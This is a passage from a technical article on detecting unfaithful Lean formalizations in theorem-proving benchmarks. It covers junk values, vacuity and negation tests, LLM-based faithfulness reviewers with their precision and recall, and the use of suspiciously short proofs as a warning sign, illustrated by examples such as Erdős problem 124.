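(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
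```

The two hypotheses mean that N is a period of W and no smaller number is. But shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so Lean's definition makes 0 a period of every word. Since n is at least 1, N is at least 3, so `hW'` applies to N' = 0 and implies that 0 is not a period. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives False this way without mentioning the words that the problem is about. Adding the guard 0 < N' removes the contradiction. A linter that looks for unguarded operations would not flag the two hypotheses, because they contain no division, subtraction or other partial function.

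For a claim that something exists, the author should try to prove the statement with a degenerate witness rather than refute it. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version left out both conditions on p. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that p = 1 then satisfies the claim, because the subgroup contains only the identity and is therefore normal.

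Degenerate inputs can also clear a statement of suspicion. In Rute's discussion, Deming Xu struggled with a miniF2F problem whose hypothesis contains three nested divisions by expressions in x:

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

The conclusion is x = 3/4, and no hypothesis rules out the three values of x that make a denominator zero. Xu thought the theorem was still correct, and checking those three values confirms it.

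| x | Denominator equal to 0 | Left side in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 + x | 8/3 |
| −4 | 2 + 2/(3 + x) | 3 |
| −11/3 | 1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x)) | 2 |

None of these equals 144/53, so the hypothesis excludes all three values. Everywhere else the divisions are ordinary, and the usual algebra gives x = 3/4. Because the guards are missing, a prover still has to treat the exceptional values separately. Xu eventually found a proof that splits into cases.

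### Deriving False from published problems

Readers of ProverBench found several defects within hours of Rute's first message. Niels Voss looked at three number theory problems and found errors in all of them. For two, he derived False from the published theorem. This is a form of the negation test, because a theorem that implies False is false. The vacuity test instead derives False from the theorem's hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is vacuously true.

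One of the two problems asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all the variables are positive integers. The Lean version introduces z as a name for xᵐ + yⁿ inside a hypothesis, then uses z in the conclusion, where it no longer has that meaning. Lean can declare an unknown name as a new variable without a warning, so the z in the conclusion can be any positive integer. Voss disproved the Lean version by setting x, y, k, m and n to 1 and z to 3, which makes 4kxy − 1 equal to 3, a divisor of z.

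The other concerns the product N of the numbers k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. In the informal problem, the remainder of N modulo p is 4 if p ≡ 3 (mod 4) and 0 if p ≡ 1 (mod 4). The Lean version uses "if … then … else", which puts p = 2 in the second case. Voss applied the theorem to p = 2 and reached a contradiction.

Excluding p = 2 would not repair the statement, because the Lean product runs over `range (p - 1)`, which contains the numbers from 0 to p − 2 and so leaves out the last factor. For p = 7, the Lean product has remainder 2, while the intended product has remainder 4. The informal claim also needs rewording for p = 3, because a remainder modulo 3 cannot be 4. An author has to repeat the tests after each repair, since there may be failures that the earlier counterexample did not expose.

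Axioms outside a theorem can also make it vacuous. One ProverBench file declares an arbitrary additive map T from pairs of integers to integers and adds the axioms T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. Alex Meiburg noticed that, because T is arbitrary, the first axiom means that every such map sends (1, 0) to 3. Eric Wieser applied it to the map that is 0 everywhere, got 0 = 3, and derived False in one line, which makes any theorem in that file provable. A vacuity test has to run in the same file as the original theorem to catch such contradictions.

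Truncating division caused a similar defect in a miniF2F problem, which assumes that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5. The Lean version writes the root as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`, where the exponent is 0, as in the earlier square-root example. Every power of the root is then 1, so the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. Thomas Zhu reported that a single call to `norm_num` on the hypothesis exposes the contradiction and that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had used the contradiction to "solve" the problem.

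Even a weak vacuity test would have caught that case, but others are harder. The vacuity checker in the 2026 audit uses only `omega` and `simp`. These tactics can refute a pair of hypotheses such as x < 0 and x > 0, but they aren't designed to search for the right value to substitute into a hypothesis about every n. Exposing the contradictions in the CombiBench problem and FormalMath's divisor-sum problem requires substituting 0, a value that a prover can choose itself.

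### Using provers to search for disproofs

Developers have used provers to clean their training data since at least 2024. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a vacuity test in which the prover tries to derive False from the hypotheses of each translated statement. One statement that failed the test assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, which is contradictory because setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1. After this test and a quality rating by a language model, 712,073 statements remained. Rute was a bit surprised that DeepSeek had apparently not applied such checks to its own benchmark, ProverBench.

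The negation test needs a program that can rewrite any theorem as its negation. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe one that parses the Lean statement and puts its variables and hypotheses under a negated "for every". Their example is the false theorem that a natural number equal to 4 is prime. They run the test on statements their prover has failed to prove.

They also train the prover to disprove statements by adding negations to its training set. When a proof attempt fails, Lean can extract the goals it left open, and these become new training problems. Since these goals may be false, their negations are added too. For problems that a language model invents, the same model votes four times on whether the formal statement is correct, and the negations of statements it marks as incorrect are also added.

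*FaithformBench* (2026) runs DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on each translated statement and its negation, and measures success over two attempts. It labels the statement "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". It has no label for vacuous statements, so one that the prover solves counts as proved.

*Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3 to propose a concrete counterexample and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove in Lean that it works. This division of work should suit junk values, because the main difficulty is often finding the exceptional input, and the rest is calculation.

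The same work creates practice problems by deleting a hypothesis from a proved theorem and asking for a counterexample to the remaining claim. In one problem, the deleted hypothesis said that the 13th term of a sequence is not 420, so the counterexample is a sequence whose 13th term is 420. An author can use this method to check whether a guard is necessary. Tao's earlier lemma about infima has a counterexample if the nonempty guard is deleted, but not if only the redundant guard is.

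Larger projects run the negation test while proofs are still in progress. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) translated most of a logic textbook into more than 4,000 Lean declarations in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. Their proving agents report "PROVED", "PARTIAL" or "FALSE" for each theorem. When the search stalls, for instance because several agents report "FALSE", the pipeline tries to prove the negation. If it succeeds, it sends the theorem to a review of its translation instead of back to the provers.

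Repairing a statement can introduce a new error. The simplest response to a counterexample is to add a hypothesis that excludes it, but this hypothesis may also exclude cases that the textbook covers. Feng and colleagues list this mistake among 13 kinds of unfaithful translation, and their pipeline checks repaired statements for it.

*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) uses a "refuter", an agent that assumes at the start that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. It looks for degenerate witnesses, errors at endpoints and missing hypotheses that a quantity is nonzero. Where possible, it writes the counterexample in Lean, and a coordinating agent reruns it before any change to the statement. The project found the refuter most useful on new statements that later work would depend on.

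If a proof already exists, testing for vacuity takes less work. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition, one about which Lean knows nothing, and compiles the old proof again. If the proof still works, it cannot have depended on the conclusion, so the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The developers added this check after a problem with an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had passed as faithful, but the hypotheses about the completeness and order of the zeros contradicted each other. The check misses contradictory hypotheses when the proof reaches its conclusion by legitimate steps, because such a proof no longer compiles after the replacement. Only a separate attempt to derive False would then reveal the contradiction.

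### What to make of an unsolved statement

If a prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the author has no certificate, but the failure can still be a reason to reread the statement. Lin and colleagues report that in a sample of unsolved problems from existing datasets such as Goedel-Pset-v1, human reviewers judged over 80% to be incorrect translations. That rate applies to large collections of machine-translated statements. In a carefully checked set of Olympiad problems, most unsolved statements may be correct but hard.

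*AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, contained three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI agent working on them. One bounded an integral from above by the area of a rectangle, although the integrand was not monotone. In all three cases, the agent kept leaving gaps in the proof and proposing ever larger reorganizations. A person then constructed explicit counterexamples. The project now recommends searching for counterexamples to every nontrivial inequality and reviewing the statement whenever a gap in its proof persists.

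The agents in the logic project had the same difficulty with a rule for deriving "for every x, A(x)" from A(y). The rule is valid only if y is arbitrary. Without that condition, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Later agents repeatedly failed to complete a proof that involved the rule, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

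The opposite mistake is to conclude that a statement is false because it is hard to prove. The prompt for *h1* calls this a fallacy and allows the model to switch to disproving the statement only if it has a counterexample that it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation.

### Comparing guarded and unguarded versions

The negation test can't detect a statement that is true because of a junk value. The earlier claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 has a valid Lean proof using x = 1, so its negation can't be proved. The vacuity test doesn't help either, because the theorem has no hypotheses that could contradict each other.

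The remedy is to add the missing guard and try to disprove the guarded version. The case for this comparison is a logical argument, not the result of a published experiment. In the example, the guard is x ≠ 1:

```lean
example : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 1 ∧ 0 < x ∧ (x ^ 2 - 1) / (x - 1) = 0 := by
  rintro ⟨x, h1, hx, h⟩
  have h2 : x - 1 ≠ 0 := sub_ne_zero.mpr h1
  have h3 : x ^ 2 - 1 = 0 := (div_eq_zero_iff.mp h).resolve_right h2
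  have h4 : (x - 1) * (x + 1) = 0 := by linear_combination h3
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h4 with h5 | h5
  · exact h2 h5
  · linarith
```

The proof starts from the assumption that such an x exists. By Mathlib's lemma `div_eq_zero_iff`, a quotient is 0 exactly when its numerator or its denominator is 0, and the guard ensures that the denominator is not 0. So x² − 1 = 0, and x is 1 or −1. The guard excludes 1 and the condition 0 < x excludes −1, so no such x exists. The unguarded version is provable and the guarded version is false, and they differ only in whether x may be 1, so the original proof must have relied on the junk value at x = 1.

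| Unguarded version | Guarded version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| provable | refutable | The truth of the original depends on a junk value |
| refutable | provable | The missing guard made the original false |
| provable | provable | The guard does not affect whether the claim is true |
| refutable | refutable | The statement has another error, or its source is false |

Writing the guard as x ≠ 1 → … under "there exists" is a mistake, because x = 1 then proves the guarded version too, and the comparison wrongly suggests that the guard makes no difference.

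Even when both versions are provable, the unguarded one may be too easy. For example, the claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)(x − 3)/(x − 1) = 0 has the intended solution x = 3, which proves both versions, but a prover can use x = 1 in the unguarded one. The author should publish the guarded version even though both are true.

The comparison is most useful for existence claims, because adding a guard as a hypothesis to a "for every" claim can never make a true theorem false. Adding a guard inside a hypothesis can, because it weakens what the prover may assume. For example, the earlier hypothesis that f(x)/x = 1 for every x is contradictory, so a prover can derive f(2) = 5 from it. Once the hypothesis covers only nonzero x, the function f(x) = x is a counterexample to that conclusion, and the comparison reveals the defect. But if the conclusion is the correct one, f(2) = 2, both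 versions are provable and the comparison does not reveal the defect. The same is true of FormalMath's problem about divisor sums, whose conclusion is true with or without the guard. Only the vacuity test shows that the unguarded version has contradictory hypotheses.

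## Using language models to compare formal and informal statements

Comparing guarded and unguarded versions shows whether a junk value matters, but not which version matches the informal problem. Linters and disproofs can't determine this because they use only the Lean code. A reviewer who also has the informal statement can distinguish cases that look identical in Lean.

| Lean statement | Informal statement | Faithful? |
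|---|---|---|
| `n / 2` in ℕ | the largest number of pairs that n people can form | yes |
| `n / 2` in ℕ | half of n | no, if n can be odd |
| for every `n : ℕ` | for every nonnegative integer n | yes |
| for every `n : ℕ` | for every positive integer n | no, it adds n = 0 |

If the informal problem lacks the guard too, the reviewer has to decide whether its author made a mistake or relied on a convention, such as not stating that a denominator is nonzero. Source problems do contain mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProverBench problem that gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The Lean version copies the wrong formula and adds a second error by omitting the definition of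 u.

Language models can do this kind of reading on thousands of problems, but they need to know Lean's conventions.

### What the reviewer is told about junk values

The prover in ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) breaks a theorem into a sketch, which is a list of unproved lemmas and a main proof that combines them. During training, a language model reviews each lemma before the system tries to prove it. The model receives the lemma, the sketch, any documentation string, and a short document called "Lean 4 Corner Cases and Junk Values". The model may use the sketch only to look up definitions, because the other lemmas could be false.

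The document lists the junk values for truncated subtraction, division by zero, square roots, logarithms, derivatives, and infinite sums and products. The prompt adds special checks for integrals and infinite sums. For example, 1 ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is true on paper if the divergent sum counts as infinite, but false in Lean, which gives the sum the value 0. The reviewer must mark a lemma "Incorrect" if it holds in ordinary mathematics but fails because of a junk value. It must also supply a proof in words or a concrete counterexample.

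One invalid lemma is enough to reject the whole sketch. A second prompt, which also includes a proof in ordinary language, repeats the junk-value check and scores the sketch's quality. The model that wrote the sketch receives a reward of 1 if the sketch has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's structural check and scores at least 0.7 for quality, and −1 otherwise.

These prompts check for junk values that make a lemma false, but not for lemmas that are true only because of a junk value. The earlier claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 would pass. This omission does little harm inside a proof, where any true lemma may be useful and the kernel checks the final theorem. A benchmark builder who reused the prompts would also need to ask whether the formal statement is true for a reason that the informal one doesn't allow.

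The document also has errors. It gives 0 as the logarithm of every negative number, so a reviewer that trusted it would reject log(−x) = log x, which Lean proves for every real x. It attributes the value 0 for infinite sets to `encard`, but that function returns ∞, and it is `ncard` that returns 0. Its example of a statement that needs a guard is that the derivative of log x is 1/x, which it calls unprovable without a condition such as x ≠ 0. Mathlib proves the `deriv` version with no condition at all:

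```lean
example (x : ℝ) : deriv Real.log x = 1 / x := by
  rw [Real.deriv_log, one_div]
```

At x = 0 the logarithm has no derivative, so the left side is 0, and 1 / 0 is also 0. The equation therefore holds without the guard, which is necessary only if the statement uses `HasDerivAt`. A reviewer that followed the document would reject this true lemma, and the sketch model would lose its reward.

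In the 2026 audit of five benchmarks, a language model compares the informal problem with the Lean statement. The prompt also includes the definition of one error category and three solved examples. The model answers yes or no, explains its answer in one to three sentences, and can flag uncertain cases for human review. It doesn't have to give a counterexample.

The prompts have no general list of junk values, and they divide the related errors among several categories. Truncation can fall under "domain mismatch" or "definition mismatch", and a missing guard on a division is a "specification error". A sum that divides by zero because it starts at 0 instead of 1 is a "quantifier/indexing mismatch". The other two categories cover errors in the informal problem and errors of logical structure, such as a missing subgoal.

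### The 92-problem audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested these prompts on 92 problems: 34 from CombiBench, 23 from ProverBench, 22 from FormalMath and 13 from ProofNet. Each model judged every problem once per category, which makes 552 classifications. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of labeled errors that it flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

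| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 for domain mismatch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.30 | 0.87 | 68.1% | 0.33 | $13.71 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 0.24 | 0.91 | 54.6% | 0.27 | $6.86 |
| Gemini Flash, extended reasoning | 0.30 | 0.85 | 65.2% | 0.44 | $8.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 51.5% | 0.32 | $3.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 39.1% | 0.13 | $2.03 |
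| Gemini Flash | 0.28 | 0.80 | 64.3% | 0.28 | $0.48 |

At a precision of 0.25, three of every four flags are false alarms. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 errors and the reviewer finds 90 of them. Someone has to read 360 flags, of which 270 are false, and 10 errors remain unnoticed. In *FormalAlign* (2024), human experts took about three hours to judge 80 pairs of informal and formal statements. At that pace, 360 flags would take 13 to 14 hours. The experts' verdicts matched the reference labels only 79.58% of the time, so human review would also introduce some errors.

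The published rates suggest about one labeled error per problem, or roughly 90 among the 552 classifications. A program that always answered "no" would then be right about 83% of the time, more often than any model in the table, without finding any errors. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a screening tool.

Some of the false alarms may be useful. If a model flags truncating division as a "domain mismatch" when the label is "definition mismatch", the audit counts a false alarm in the first category and possibly a missed error in the second. A person who read the model's explanation would still find the defect. The audit doesn't report how many false alarms were of this kind.

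The domain-mismatch scores are middling. The two main models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, did best on definition mismatches, with F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.54 respectively. Claude did worst on formalization errors, at 0.18, and GPT-5.2 did worst on errors in the informal problem, at 0.10. None of these scores measures detection of junk values specifically. The domain-mismatch category includes wrong types that cause no truncation and excludes most unguarded divisions.

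The rates also don't show how many defects a benchmark builder should expect, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose problems that already had labels, either from community reports or from comparisons between original and corrected versions. Precision would probably be much lower on a cleaner benchmark. Claude's reported recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the cases without the error in question. If only 20 of 1,000 classifications involved a real error, the same rates would produce about 17 correct flags and 343 false ones, a precision of about 5%.

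Money is a smaller obstacle. Running all six prompts on FormalMath's 5,560 problems would cost about $830 with Claude using extended reasoning, or $29 with the plain version of Gemini Flash. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running the linter first, then screening with a model, and leaving the final decision to a person.

### Newer models

The audit's models date from 2025. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, 296 of them unfaithful. Given the relevant definitions from the source textbook, a model has to match each phrase of the informal statement with the corresponding Lean code and label each match faithful or unfaithful.

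On FaithAlign, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 for defects, 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. These figures imply a rate of about 71% for items with a single defect. The scores aren't comparable with the audit's, because FaithAlign gives credit for locating the error, while the audit gives credit only for naming its category. They suggest that a newer model can often find one error but miss another, so an author should repeat the review after each repair.

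Astra was particularly weak on context, failing to match 68.6% of the defective links that depended on surrounding material. The verdict on a junk value can depend on such material. For example, a textbook may state in its first chapter whether its natural numbers include 0, and an exercise 200 pages later relies on that convention. In a companion test, the researchers withheld the context, which left 85 items that nobody could judge from the remaining text. Astra correctly labeled 28.2% of them as undecidable. A definite verdict in such a case relies on a guess about the convention.

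*MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, includes its own set of labeled pairs for evaluating how well models compare formal and informal statements. Its evaluation also found "clear room for improvement" in both strong language-model judges and models trained for the task.

One study found more favorable results for translations that the models accepted. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) counted a translation as faithful only if both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it so. A Lean expert checked 138 accepted translations and rated only 3 below the threshold. However, the expert could see the models' scores. The expert also didn't check any rejected translations, so the result doesn't show how many faithful ones the models rejected.

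### When a program acts on the verdict

False alarms waste a human reader's time. They can do more damage if another model rewrites every statement that the reviewing model rejects. For example, if the reviewing model flags the truncated subtraction in (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², the rewriting model could add the needless hypothesis b ≤ a.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyze such loops mathematically. Let c be the share of problems for which a loop returns a correct formalization that passes all its checks, and w the share for which it returns an incorrect one that passes. Now add a reviewer that rejects a fraction f of those correct results and accepts a fraction m of the incorrect ones. If the sequence of candidate formalizations stays the same, the new share of incorrect results, w′, satisfies

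m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f.

The upper bound exceeds w because when the reviewer rejects a correct version, the loop moves on to later candidates, and one of those may be wrong but pass. For example, if c = 0.70, w = 0.20, f = 0.35 and m = 0.13, the share of incorrect results could fall to 2.6% or rise to 44.5%. If f were 0, adding the reviewer could not raise this share.

They also prove that refinement can turn a correct first draft into an incorrect final version only if some check wrongly rejected the draft. In their experiments, some harmful changes got through even though the reviewers had flagged them, because the loop prioritized progress with the proof assistant. A pipeline that repairs statements should therefore not let successful compilation override a warning about meaning.

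### When the reviewer shares the author's mistake

A model that wrote `n - 1` for ordinary subtraction may interpret it the same way when it reviews the statement, in which case its approval adds little evidence. This objection partly applies to the experiments by Xu and colleagues because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both drafted the formalizations and gave the final fidelity ratings, although GPT-5.4-mini reviewed the statements inside the loop.

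The simplest response is to use a different model. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites evidence from language processing that panels of judges from different model families reduce the bias of a single model. It also compares its judge with human reviewers, who assess both accepted and rejected statements without knowing the judge's verdicts. But models from different companies learn from many of the same textbooks, where `n - 1` nearly always means ordinary subtraction, so they may still make the same mistakes.

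Another approach, used in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), has one model translate the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original informal statement. A judge then compares the two informal versions. This prevents the translator from filling gaps with what the original was supposed to mean. It works less well for junk values, because a natural translation of `(x ^ 2 - 1) / (x - 1) = 0` is the textbook equation itself, so the judge would see no difference. The translator would have to spell out Lean's convention for division by zero, for example "the quotient, taken as 0 when x = 1".

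The same project counts a Lean statement as reasonable if it is faithful to the original or stronger than it. This criterion suits theorems that already have proofs. In an unproved benchmark problem, however, a missing guard can make the statement stronger by adding the case n = 0, which may be false.

Requiring reviewers to give evidence makes shared assumptions easier to expose. If a reviewer claims that a guard is missing, it can name an input at which the two statements differ, and Lean can evaluate the formal one there. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a review tool around such tests in *ProofPatch*. In one example, the tool drops the hypothesis m ≤ n from the theorem n − m + m = n on the natural numbers. A random test that took 0.4 seconds then shows that the hypothesis is needed by finding n = 0 and m = 1, where the left side is 1.

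Evidence of this kind flagged unfaithful statements with a precision of 0.88 to 0.96 on a set of 1,527 labeled statements, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for the audit, although the two test sets differ. The tests may still miss many errors, because a statement that a junk value makes true has no counterexample.

A person must also compare the formal statement with the informal one, because the evidence doesn't include that comparison. In another of the tool's examples, a theorem assumes lo ≤ hi, but its proof still works without that assumption. The reviewer rejects the theorem because the informal version doesn't have the assumption. If the informal version had included it, the same evidence would not have been a reason to reject the theorem.

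A human decision about a theorem can go out of date when someone edits a definition the theorem uses, even if the theorem's text stays the same. Che and colleagues therefore store each decision with a fingerprint of the statement and of every project definition it depends on. If any of these changes and Lean can't confirm that the new version is equivalent to the old one, the tool sends the statement back for review.

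## Checking accepted proofs that are suspiciously short

A proof shows why a formal statement is true, and the reason is sometimes the wrong one. Fermat's little theorem implies, for example, that every odd prime p divides 1 − 2ᵖ⁻¹. For p = 5, this number is 1 − 16 = −15. A translation into the natural numbers has a two-line proof:

```lean
theorem fermat_two (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : p ≠ 2) :
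    p ∣ 1 - 2 ^ (p - 1) := by
  rw [Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le Nat.one_le_two_pow]
  exact dvd_zero p
```

The power of 2 is at least 1, so subtracting it from 1 with truncated subtraction gives 0, and every number divides 0. The proof never uses the fact that p is prime. The same two lines would prove the claim for p = 4, although 4 does not divide 1 − 8 = −7.

Trying to disprove this statement would not expose the problem, because both the Lean version and the original theorem are true. A linter would flag the subtraction, but it also flags many harmless ones. The short proof is a more specific clue, because the textbook proof of Fermat's theorem needs a nontrivial idea.

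A very short proof is stronger evidence of a defective statement when few sound statements have one. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 statements are weaker than intended, and that 30 of these have very short proofs. If only 10 of the 950 sound statements also have very short proofs, then 30 of the 40 short proofs, or 75%, belong to defective statements. If 190 sound statements have them, the share falls to 30 of 220, or 14%. A short proof is therefore strong evidence of a defect for hard Olympiad problems and weak evidence in a set that includes routine exercises. The estimate of difficulty has to come from outside Lean, for instance from a problem's position in a contest or the length of its published solution.

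### Running automation before release

An author can look for easy proofs before publishing a benchmark. The cheapest way is to try a fixed list of standard tactics on every statement:

```lean
macro "try_easy" : tactic =>
  `(tactic| first
    | rfl
    | omega
    | (norm_num at *; done)
    | (simp_all; done)
    | grind)
```

Lean tries each tactic in turn and stops at the first that succeeds. `done` rejects a tactic that simplified the goal without proving it. The author then reads every statement that the macro proves and asks whether it should be so easy. The macro would prove the earlier miniF2F problem about the fourth root of 11, because `norm_num` alone finds the contradiction in its hypothesis. It probably wouldn't prove the claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0, because these tactics aren't designed to guess a witness such as x = 1, although a prover can.

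Google DeepMind runs its prover AlphaProof in this way on formal-conjectures, its public repository of Lean statements. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the repository contains 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open research conjectures. AlphaProof attempts new submissions before maintainers accept them, and provers regularly try to prove or disprove existing statements. Manual inspection of the results "primarily reveals misformalizations", the paper's term for unfaithful statements. Any result on an open conjecture also triggers a manual check.

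The maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations. They classify 103 of these (35%) as semantic errors, meaning that the author overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation. This category includes truncated subtraction, but also errors that involve no junk value. The counts are by type of error, so they don't show how many errors were found through an easy proof.

One of these corrections fixed a definition that had made a deep theorem trivial. In a group with finitely many generators, count the elements that are products of at most n generators or their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if this count never exceeds C · nᵈ for some constants C and d. The repository's definition required the bound for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, for the identity element, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. So d had to be 0, which meant the count could never exceed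 C, and only finite groups satisfied the definition.

Gromov proved in 1981 that every group with polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. Under the faulty definition, only finite groups have polynomial growth, so the theorem would follow at once, because the trivial subgroup of a finite group has finite index. The maintainers fixed the definition by requiring n > 0. The error did not come from a junk value, since 0ᵈ = 0 for positive d is ordinary arithmetic, but an unguarded division at n = 0 can make a theorem trivial in the same way.

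A faulty definition can also make a statement that should be easy to prove false. The repository includes 2,144 sanity tests of its definitions, nearly all with proofs. A test stating that the integers have polynomial growth would have been false under the faulty definition, and disproving it would have exposed the error.

Looking for easy proofs still misses most unfaithful statements. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest mainly sanity tests. The audit found 14 that were unfaithful:

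| Effect of the error | Statements |
|---|---|
| The problem changes slightly but is at least as hard | 7 |
| Nobody can prove the statement as written | 4 |
| The statement is weaker than intended | 3 |

At most two of the three weaker statements had a trivial shortcut, so a search for easy proofs would have exposed at most two of the 14.

### Erdős problem 124

The best-known short proof of this kind concerns sums of powers of several different bases. Each base d is at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the given bases, using each power of each base at most once.

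In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on the formal-conjectures version of the problem, and it produced a complete Lean proof. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted the result on the Lean community's forum and asked whether it was a big deal. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard asked for an expert to confirm that the formal statement was right. He had noticed what seemed to be an issue with it, and he pointed out that the proof was very short.

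Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, replied the same day. Aristotle had solved a problem that Erdős had posed, but it was the easier of two versions. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the harder one in a 1996 paper. That version excludes small powers, including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the second condition, the bases could all be even, and their powers could never add up to an odd number. Erdős posed the easier version, which allows 1, in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant to write the harder one and made a mistake.

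The easier version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. List all the powers in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each base. If each term is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list. The powers satisfy this condition for a simple reason:

1. Let N be the next term. For a base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least N.
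2. The smaller powers 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the smaller powers together add up to at least N − 1.

Once the small powers are gone, the sum in step 2 is too small and the argument fails.

No junk value was involved. Bloom confirmed that the formal proof settled a problem Erdős had posed, and the argument above uses only ordinary arithmetic. The two versions already differed in Erdős's own writing. A junk value could easily have entered, though, because the condition on the bases contains a subtraction and a division. In the natural numbers, 1 / (d - 1) is 0 for every d ≥ 3, so the condition would have become 0 ≥ 1, making the statement vacuous.

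The formal statement did have a separate error. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it initially included an unintended hypothesis that made it weaker than the 1997 question. Aristotle's proof didn't use this hypothesis, so it also proves the corrected statement.

Forum members disagreed about how much a proof's length reveals. Buzzard cited a theorem of logic showing that some provable statements have only enormously long proofs. James Hanson objected that the statements this theorem produces are artificial, and that nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Timothy Chow considered length only part of what makes a problem hard. Mathematicians completed the famously long proof of the classification of finite simple groups, while some unsolved conjectures presumably have much shorter proofs that nobody has found.

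How long a problem has been open is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Bloom had added problem 124 to his website without trying to solve it, and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to address 13 Erdős problems listed as open, and for nine of them it found existing solutions in the literature. They say the problems it resolved were still listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. In such a collection, a short proof is a reason to reread the statement but only weak evidence of an error.

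### Ranking solved problems after release

Once provers have attempted a benchmark, its maintainers can rank the accepted proofs by length or search effort and read the most surprising ones first. Both measures can mislead. One call to `omega` takes a single line but can generate a large proof term, the object the kernel checks. Language models also write long proofs of easy facts. Line count is therefore best for comparing proofs by the same prover, and proof term size is a useful second measure.

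Effort can be measured in money or time. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), with a limit of $50 per attempt, and recorded the cost of reaching each proof or disproof. The average was $6 to $10, depending on the model, and the maximum was $47. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147 conjectures.

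An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures. Human reviewers checked all 44 and found no misformalizations. If those 44 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, or about ten unfaithful statements among 147. Adamczewski did not validate the statements further, but considers it likely that some are misformalized and that these are easier to resolve, so the proofs that were easiest to find are the natural place to start reading.

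Small differences in cost mean little, however. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and its two disproofs of problem 1 cost $405 and $1,384. Since the cost can vary by a factor of three to six for the same model on the same statement, only a much larger gap between expected and actual effort is informative.

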